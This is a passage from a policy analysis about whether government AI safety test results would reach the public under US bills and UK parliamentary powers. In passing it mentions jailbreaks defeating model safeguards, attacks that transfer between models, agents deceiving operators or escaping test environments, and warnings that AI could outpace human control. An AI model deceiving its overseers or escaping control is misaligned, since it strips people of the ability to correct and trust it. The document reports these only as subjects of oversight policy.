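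Courts have enforced the rule. In *Everytown for Gun Safety v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2020), the appeals court in New York held that a 2012 restriction on gun-tracing data did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it did not cite the paragraph. Unlike section 5(r), though, that restriction did not mention FOIA.

Commerce would argue that it does not need Exemption 3, because one Congress cannot bind the next and another section of the same title allows a later law to modify FOIA if it does so expressly. Section 5(r) has no purpose other than to modify FOIA, so a court would probably enforce it. A requester would still have a reasonable argument, and Congress could remove the doubt by citing "(b)(3)" in the section.

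Losing that argument might matter little to Commerce, because Exemption 4 would protect much of the same material. An IVO is a private organisation, so its findings, unlike CAISI's, would be information "obtained from a person". If Congress moved testing from CAISI to private assessors, the results would therefore be harder to get under FOIA, even though companies would have to publish part of them.

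Section 5(r) would not cover incident reports, summaries of internal risks or full copies of transparency reports, because developers would submit these under a different section. The bill tells the under secretary to restrict access to incident and internal-risk reports but creates no FOIA exemption for them, so Commerce would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions to withhold them. Section 5(r) also would not clearly cover what officials write themselves, such as a decision that a company redacted too much.

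### Emergency orders and the government's findings

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer could ask for a hearing, where it would see the information the Secretary relied on. While the provisional order was in force, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order after making a new finding.

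A final order must name the developer and the model and include the Secretary's written finding, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. Under section 8(h), the Secretary "shall publish" every final order and renewal, so the government's written findings against a named American model would become public, apart from redactions. A court could enforce this duty, whereas the House bill on the centre only permits publication. However, a plaintiff would have to show standing, and the FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for publication.

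The Secretary would decide what to redact, on much the same grounds that a developer could use, and would have to explain the redactions. The bill provides no review of these redactions. In a case about a jailbreak, the published finding might confirm that the safeguards had failed and leave out nearly everything else.

The tests behind the finding might also stay secret. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must prepare a technical assessment and include it "with the written statement". That suggests they would publish both together, but the rules on notifying Congress list the two as separate documents, so the Secretary could argue that only the statement belongs to the order.

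Provisional orders would not have to be public. The Secretary would send each one within three days to the House and Senate committees responsible for commerce and the judiciary, with the preliminary reasons and any technical assessment. If the Secretary later withdrew the order, that decision and the basis for it would be published. If the order expired after 45 days, the Secretary would have to tell Congress but not the public.

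A provisional order would have covered the whole 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models. Under section 8, the committees would have received the reasons by 15 June, and the public would have received an explanation after the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. If officials had instead let the order expire on 27 July, the public would have received no explanation.

Section 8 might not have applied. The bill would make that section the government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could argue that the fear of foreign military use, which Reuters found in Lutnick's letter, is a different ground and keep using export controls, which carry no such duty to publish.

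### The state laws it would replace

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. These laws require companies to disclose information, but they cannot make CAISI publish anything, because a state cannot give orders to a federal agency.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the FRONTIER Act's rules for developers. Large developers must publish a risk framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law exempts those reports from California's public records act, and the office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about them. Companies may redact what they publish for reasons similar to those in the federal bill. The law does not require an outside audit.

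New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended this year, it also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee companies and issue annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than the other two laws by requiring independent audits. It is unclear how much of an auditor's report the public would see.

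The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably override most of this. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could argue that a law already in force is not "new", but the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. According to Saxena, Trahan's office has said the sponsors' legislation would federalize all three states' frontier safety laws.

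The new version described in her November summary would change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would let stronger state laws stand. A state could then require companies to publish more than the federal minimum, perhaps including what government testers told them.

Opponents sometimes criticise a time limit that is no longer in the bill. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year ban on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The June draft had the three-year limit, but the ban in the introduced bill has no end date, so his objection should apply to it even more strongly.

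### Can a private report replace a government finding?

The best argument for relying on IVOs is that they would see more than CAISI does and be harder to silence. CAISI depends on what companies choose to provide, but an IVO would have a legal right to documents, staff and systems, including those behind unreleased models. A White House official could not tell an IVO to pause its reports, and a company could not legally refuse to publish them.

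Supporters add that private assessors can adapt faster than the law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of fixing technical standards in statute. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would provide some of this accountability by revoking an IVO's licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to put their warnings in writing.

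The best argument against this arrangement is that the company would choose its own assessor and, presumably, pay it. Bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The bill tries to limit the problem through conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO report on whether IVOs are independent. But it would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, removing a usual penalty for careless work.

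An IVO would judge whether a company manages its risks well enough, given the benefits of its models, whereas CAISI measures what a model can do, sometimes with help from agencies that hold classified knowledge about weapons. An IVO could make its judgement without publishing any scores. A private assessor without security clearances could also miss a danger that those agencies would recognise.

A frank IVO report might be at least as useful as a CAISI report to a business deciding whether to use a model, but it is a poor substitute when the aim is to hold the government to account. An IVO's report on Fable 5 could have covered how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, but not whether CAISI had found the jailbreak before the Commerce Department acted.

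Developers usually receive CAISI's results, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to give an IVO all the information it reasonably needs. An IVO could therefore read CAISI's unclassified findings on Alder and discuss them in a report that Larkfield had to publish. Larkfield could black out the details of a weakness but would have no obvious ground for hiding the fact that CAISI had found one.

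## Bills that would make government testing mandatory

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI companies hire private assessors, but government testing would stay voluntary. Two other bills would require developers to open their models to government testers. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed something similar but has not yet written a bill, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which private evaluators would do the testing. None of the four is known to require the government to publish what the testers find.

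| Proposal | Who would test | Who would have to receive the results | What the public would have to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Energy Department | The developer; Congress, in summary | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer, as recommendations | No duty reported |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Government and independent experts | Not yet settled | Developers' own account of risks |
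| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Commerce, if a risk is imminent | Developers' own reports on new models |

### Energy Department testing under S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a programme to evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure buildings, scientists with security clearances and very large computers.

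Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data, model weights and design details. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would ban release only for developers that don't take part in the programme. A developer that cooperated could still sell a model that did badly in every test. Congress would later use the programme's results to decide what should count as too dangerous.

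The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns about superintelligence. Its analysis *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is favourable, but expresses regret that the bill would not require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The bill may reach a little further, because it counts a company as a developer once the company takes steps to start a training run, and the Secretary could then request materials. But the company would not have to tell the Secretary that a run had begun.

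The programme would have to give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that would "summarize and analyze outcomes from testing". The Secretary would update the plan every year until the programme ended after seven years. The plan would not have to name models or give their scores.

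Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't require any report to the public, and its text uses the word "transparency" only once, as a reason for holding classified assessments by outside testers. The sponsors described something more open. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley promised that "Congress and the American people can be better informed", and Blumenthal spoke of "providing the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI.

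The 2022 law on reports to Congress would probably still require the yearly plan to be posted online, minus anything FOIA exempts. S. 2938 also adds no FOIA exemption and has no consent clause, so a requester would be better off in that respect than under the House bill on CAISI.

The obstacle is the bill's instruction to offer "standardized and classified testing". The text does not say that only some of the tests would be classified, although Biometric Update read it that way. A requester could argue that calling the testing classified does not classify every document it produces, because officials must still find that releasing a particular record would damage national security. Officials would struggle to show this for some of the bill's subjects, such as harm to "healthy labor markets". They would have no trouble with a test of whether a model could help design a nuclear bomb, because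 the Atomic Energy Act automatically restricts such information.

The bill also has no rule protecting the weights and training data that companies would hand over. Developers would surely ask for one before it passed, and an amendment meant to protect Larkfield's weights could easily be worded broadly enough to cover Alder's results. The consent clause in H.R. 9363 has the same problem.

S. 2938 has had no known hearing or vote since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists as the latest action. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill in September 2026 (Solender's article links to its text). They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. By the end of the month Hawley was promoting a different bill, which would make companies liable for harm done by recklessly designed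 agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to write the rules, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

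The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review once, by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. This power is much stronger than the one in S. 2938, under which a bad result would not stop a release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Unless someone announced the outcome, customers could not tell whether the NSA had been satisfied with Alder or had run out of time.

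Press accounts of the bill, including New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, describe no duty to publish the findings or report them to Congress, but they are short and could have omitted one. Gottheimer has stressed the need for congressional briefings, and the House Intelligence Committee is one of the two committees that received the bill, so some members would probably hear about the results in private.

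Gottheimer chose the NSA on the grounds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is hard to dispute for weapons and hacking, but the NSA is close to the worst choice for anyone hoping to read the results.

The NSA has its own secrecy law, Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which protects "any information with respect to the activities" of the agency. Courts accept it as grounds for withholding even unclassified records under Exemption 3, and the 2009 citation rule does not affect it because the law is older. A requester who wanted a score from NIST could argue that the government had produced the number itself, or that the report was final, but neither argument would help against the NSA.

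This protection can cover even whether records exist. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that it had asked the NSA for help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested records of the NSA's relationship with Google. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to confirm or deny that it had any. A request for the NSA's testing arrangements with an AI company would probably get the same answer.

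The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in other people's systems, which also gives it a motive for secrecy that CAISI lacks. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before warning the company. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. If the NSA found a way past the safeguards of a chatbot that foreign officials use, it might prefer to keep the method for itself.

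The agency does sometimes publish what it finds. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about another serious Windows flaw and issued a public advisory the day the company released a fix. But nobody could have compelled the agency to publish it.

### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on 7 October 2026. Under them, NIST would set safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give these testers and auditors the access they needed.

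A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national-security experts, while outside testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The national-security testers' findings would be much more likely to be classified, and so less likely to be published.

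The framework would require developers to tell the public about potential risks and what they were doing about them, and to report safety incidents. Larkfield would describe Alder's weaknesses in its own words, and government testers who disagreed would have no stated duty to say so. Continuous testing could also make results harder to obtain, because an agency that never finishes testing a model can describe every result as preliminary.

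Much of this could change. The aide said that the framework could become more than one bill and that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations. Cantwell will probably chair the committee again in January, which would give her considerable influence over the wording.

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The Reuters report, reposted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), does not mention who would see the auditors' results. President Trump said at the time that existing powers were adequate.

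A day after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory evaluations that were "substantive, transparent, and independent" (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). One signatory was Consumer Reports, whose publisher had sued for the government's hearing-aid tests in the 1960s. The groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do. Their letter does not specify whether testers should publish their results or only show them to officials, and a bill that required either could be called "transparent".

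### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish a report on each new one and submit to regular assessment by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, but it would not make government testing mandatory. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

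An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the threshold for harm would be the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

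Anthropic's draft federal AI safety law would require developers to "be transparent to the public about their findings", meaning the developers' own findings, a company spokesperson told AFP (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). The draft is based on a policy framework that Anthropic released in June, under which companies would publish summaries of their test results and regular risk reports (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Press accounts do not mention a duty to publish the evaluators' reports, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require publishing them in redacted form.

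Giving a judge a role might make more of the findings public. Court filings in the United States are normally public, and a judge who seals them has to weigh the public's interest in access. If Commerce sued to suspend Alder, it would have to put its evidence before the court, and reporters could oppose a request to seal it. By contrast, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would go only to congressional committees. But judges often seal trade secrets and security details, and a finding that fell short of an imminent risk would never reach a court.

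Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts dated 5 November 2026, still described it as an early, private draft.

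### What compulsory access would change

The main argument for the consent clause in H.R. 9363 is that testers depend on companies' goodwill. S. 2938 and Gottheimer's bill would end that dependence, so Larkfield could no longer make a veto over publication a condition of taking part.

Removing that obstacle does not create a duty to publish, and reliance on companies' goodwill may not be the main obstacle anyway. Administration officials, not developers, reportedly gave the instruction to pause CAISI's reports, and they could give the same instruction to a mandatory programme. Under the present voluntary order, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A bill could make the reviews compulsory without requiring any of this disclosure.

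Mandatory testing would once have helped FOIA requesters too, because courts made it harder for agencies to withhold information that companies were required to submit. Since *Argus Leader*, an agency can keep Larkfield's documents secret on much the same grounds whether the company volunteered them or had to submit them.

Compulsory testing could even reduce what the public learns. Companies that volunteer for tests sometimes say so publicly and describe the results, partly to look responsible. A company gets less credit for obeying the law, and it could not publish the results if they were classified.

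### The security argument for secrecy

Officials have a serious reason not to publish everything, because some findings could help attackers. Exploiting an ordinary software flaw usually takes some skill, but a jailbreak can be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Scores alone can also help, since a table of how well each model assists with a pathogen shows an attacker which one to try. Test questions can be sensitive too, because they reveal which steps in making a weapon experts consider difficult.

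Waiting for a fix before publishing a weakness works less well for AI models than for most software. Larkfield can change the filter on a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. An attack that works on one model may also work on its competitors. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on openly available models and found that they often worked on commercial chatbots too. Publishing Alder's weakness after Larkfield had repaired it might still endanger the users of other models.

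These are good reasons to withhold a test's method, but they apply much less to its conclusion. Officials could announce that Alder's safeguards against biological misuse had failed, and whether Larkfield had fixed them, without describing the prompts. They could release scores after a delay, with the questions blacked out. UK AISI's report on how often GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in simulation showed that the problem existed and roughly how common it was, which is far less than an attacker would need.

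Secrecy also creates security risks, because hospitals and banks that don't know about a weakness can't take precautions against it. The five Democratic senators who complained about the suspension of Anthropic's models argued that a "black-box" process could push foreign customers towards Chinese models (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

A harder question is who decides what is too dangerous to release. If the testing agency does, it can withhold an embarrassing conclusion by calling it dangerous. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in surveillance law. Since 2015, the director of national intelligence has had to review significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance and publish as much of them as practicable. If an opinion must stay secret, the government has to publish an unclassified summary of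 the legal ruling instead. Some opinions have come out a year late with long passages missing, but they have revealed violations that the government had not announced.

Gottheimer has already supported a smaller duty of this kind. In June 2025 he introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) with Representative Darin LaHood. The bill would have the NSA write a guide to protecting AI technology from theft. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA would also have to give the intelligence committees two reports, each with an unclassified version for the public. Advice on preventing theft is easier to publish than a judgement on a named company's product, but a clause in the American AI Security Act could similarly require a short public statement for each model reviewed. The statement would name the model and say whether the NSA finished its review in time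 and whether the developer carried out its recommendations.

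## Parliamentary scrutiny of the UK institute

The British government has no equivalent of H.R. 9363 before Parliament. It promised in 2024 to give UK AISI a basis in law but does not appear to have published a draft bill. MPs and peers who want to know what the institute has found must rely on Parliament's general powers over ministers, officials and private witnesses. The strongest of these, a House of Commons motion called a humble address, could probably force the release of an evaluation report, but only if the Commons passed it, and the governing party normally controls such votes.

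### What "domestic" means in Britain

Most of the models that UK AISI is known to have tested are American, so a British rule about domestic models might cover very little. Google DeepMind is the difficult case, because it is still based in London and was an independent British company until Google bought it in 2014. An October 2026 Reuters report, republished by The Indian Express as *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which would make DeepMind's Gemini models foreign.

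The government has avoided the question. In a written statement of February 2025, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025), the government praised American companies for taking security seriously but wanted to scrutinise all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin".

Parliament's own powers over a company depend more on where the company is than on who owns it. The Commons can order people in the United Kingdom to produce documents, but it cannot enforce an order abroad. In November 2018 the Commons culture committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software developer who was suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee sent an official to his hotel, made him hand over the documents and published about 250 pages of them. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed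 in the United States and repeatedly declined to appear.

Many of the people who build Gemini work in London, which makes it domestic in the way most useful to MPs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. An MP could try to get those results in several ways.

### Written questions

Any MP or peer can put a written question to a minister, who answers it on the public record. The minister can decline if the information is commercially confidential, if releasing it would endanger national security, or if compiling it would cost too much. The Speaker does not rule on whether an answer is good enough. Under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, they are expected to be as open as possible and to resign if they knowingly mislead Parliament, so a vague answer is much safer for them than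 a false one.

Ministers' answers about the institute have been general. In October 2025 a member asked about making pre-release tests compulsory. Narayan replied that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He gave the same figure six months later (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Either the institute had tested few new models in between or the minister was reusing an old number. No minister is known to have given Parliament the text of a testing agreement.

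Peers raised the subject on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told them that UK AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, and that this had helped to identify risks (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The minister's opening answer did not describe the risks. One speaker wanted the government to have a legal power to delay or prevent releases.

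Ministers have been more specific when they wanted people to act on a finding. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (15 April 2026), they told business leaders that UK AISI's tests had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than other models. The letter was useful to companies deciding how much to spend on security, but ministers chose to release the finding, and no MP could have forced them to.

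### Select committees and their witnesses

Select committees, small groups of backbench MPs, can press harder for information. Under Standing Order No. 152, those that shadow government departments may "send for persons, papers and records".

This power is limited against the government. A committee cannot order an MP or peer to attend, and ministers are normally one or the other. By long practice, only the whole House can order papers from a department headed by a secretary of state. UK AISI's report on Gemini 4 Argon would be a government paper, so a committee could ask for it but probably could not demand it.

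Committees face similar limits when they question the testers. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules they give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. Ministers normally choose which official appears. A committee can insist on a particular person, but that person must still follow the minister's instructions about what to disclose. The rules tell officials to be helpful and allow them to give sensitive evidence in private. The Commons has never formally accepted the rules, but committees usually work within them.

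A committee has more power over a company. If UK AISI had sent its results to Google DeepMind, a committee could order the company to hand over its copy, just as a US committee could subpoena OpenAI's copy of a CAISI report. The UK committee could then publish the results without fear of a lawsuit, because the Bill of Rights 1689 and the Parliamentary Papers Act 1840 protect parliamentary proceedings and publications.

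A company that refused would risk being in contempt of Parliament, but the penalty is mostly embarrassment. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused an order to appear before the culture committee in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019. Three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Google has more to lose than Cummings did, because it sells to the British government and wants to influence British law. Most large companies comply to avoid the publicity.

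### What committees have asked about the institute

In a report on the governance of AI published in May 2024, shortly before the general election, the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, summarise the findings and say whether developers had changed anything as a result. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

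The Labour government that took office in July answered the report. According to Radmore's summary in *Government responds on governance of AI*, it agreed to legislate, consult on its plans and put the institute on a statutory footing. The summary is only a few sentences long and mentions no list of tested models or refusals.

In February 2025, when the government renamed the institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the science committee's chair, promising to "continue to update both Houses on the work of the AI Security Institute". He did not commit to including test results in those updates.

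The Business and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute in 2026. It questioned Narayan and two other ministers on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026) and asked that month to meet UK AISI. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week" and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The delay may have been due to disorganisation rather than reluctance, but the committee waited almost two months for a reply and did not order anyone to attend.

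The committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, got its hearing on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had resigned over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including some about how they work with UK AISI. The institute appeared afterwards with senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The hearing began a long-term inquiry, which the committee announced the next day.

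The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on the subject, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the institute's lack of legal powers to access models. It also covers independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and incident reporting. None of the ten gaps concerns the publication of the institute's own findings.

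The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, would be able to require outside verification, pause dangerous training and stop a model's release. UK AISI would give technical evidence to ministers, who would decide how much risk society should accept. The institute would still report mainly to the government. By convention, the government replies to committee reports within two months, so its reply is due in January 2027.

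On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Committees can recommend legislation, but the government controls most of the parliamentary time available to pass it.

### The prime minister's letter from the institute

MPs got the institute's general view of the risks more quickly, because the prime minister wanted them to have it. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other select committees. He quoted a letter UK AISI had sent him the day before. In it, the institute warned that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and restrain it if development continued on its present path, though it stressed that there was great uncertainty (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace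 human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) went online the same afternoon. That evening the government also released Burnham's letter on AI, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, while the British prime minister told UK AISI to publish. In both countries, though, publication depends on what the head of government wants. The passages of the letter that Burnham and Reuters quoted are about AI development in general, and they support his call for an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He might be less keen for UK AISI to publish a finding that embarrassed a company whose cooperation he was seeking.

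### The humble address

In a humble address, the House formally asks the monarch to have ministers produce particular papers. In practice, this is an order to the government. It can cover papers held by a secretary of state, which fills the main gap in the committees' powers.

MPs used a humble address in November 2018 to demand the full legal advice on Theresa May's Brexit agreement. Ministers published only a summary, arguing that the government's lawyers must be able to advise in confidence. On 4 December the Commons voted by 311 to 293 to find ministers in contempt, and the government released the attorney general's advice the next day. He had warned that special trading arrangements for Northern Ireland could "endure indefinitely", which damaged support for the agreement.

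A humble address can make a government hand over confidential legal advice, so it could also make one hand over a test report. MPs could word it to cover "the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon", the institute's testing agreement with Google DeepMind, or both. They could also ask ministers to send the papers only to a committee, as MPs did in November 2017 with the government's studies of Brexit's effects on different industries.

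Classified findings would be harder to obtain, but MPs have found a way to get sensitive papers examined without making them public. In February 2026 they demanded the files on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, and the government agreed to send the Intelligence and Security Committee any papers it considered too damaging to national security or international relations to publish. The same arrangement would suit a report that explained how to defeat a model's safeguards.

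The main difficulty is winning the vote. May had no majority in 2018, but Labour won a large one in 2024. Opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days in each session. The Liberal Democrats, the third-largest party, normally get three of those days and could use one for a humble address. Their leader, Ed Davey, has questioned Burnham about the institute. Labour MPs could vote the address down, or the government could give way to avoid a public argument about secrecy. No party is known to have proposed a humble address about UK AISI.

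### The security committee and the auditor

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees MI5, MI6 and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, can see secret papers that other committees cannot. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the agencies must give it the information it asks for unless a secretary of state vetoes the request. It also oversees other parts of government listed in an agreement with the prime minister, but UK AISI does not seem to be on the published list. The committee could ask GCHQ what it had learned from the institute, or ask the prime minister to extend the list.

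The prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports before Parliament receives them, and also influences when they are published. In 2019 the committee finished a report on Russian interference in British politics, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. A finding sent to this committee would therefore reach a few trusted parliamentarians, who could not publish it.

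The National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, has a firmer right to documents. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the NAO's head see any papers in a department's custody that an audit reasonably requires, and a court could in principle enforce this right. The NAO publishes its reports, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee then question officials about them.

Under the act, the NAO cannot question the merits of a policy, but it could examine whether UK AISI gives value for money, for example by asking how many tests led developers to fix something or how often a developer delayed access. The government already publishes a little about this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the technology department's latest annual report as evidence that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.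 The NAO would probably also publish totals rather than describe a weakness in a named model. There is no known NAO report devoted to the institute, though its growing budget makes one more likely.

### The withheld Anthropic model

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 is the best test so far of what Parliament learns when a company stops cooperating. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of approved organisations on 1 September 2026. The following week, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let UK AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

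Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report, quotes a British government source who feared that the institute would stop getting the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation.

Davey raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. LBC does not report him confirming or denying that Anthropic had withheld the model. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied it, but told reporters that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

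Later that month, de Zoete gave a parliamentary committee a clearer answer. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This confirmed that UK AISI, which is outside the US, did not have access. De Zoete also wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). He may have thought missing one model was tolerable, or this may have been the most reassuring description available.

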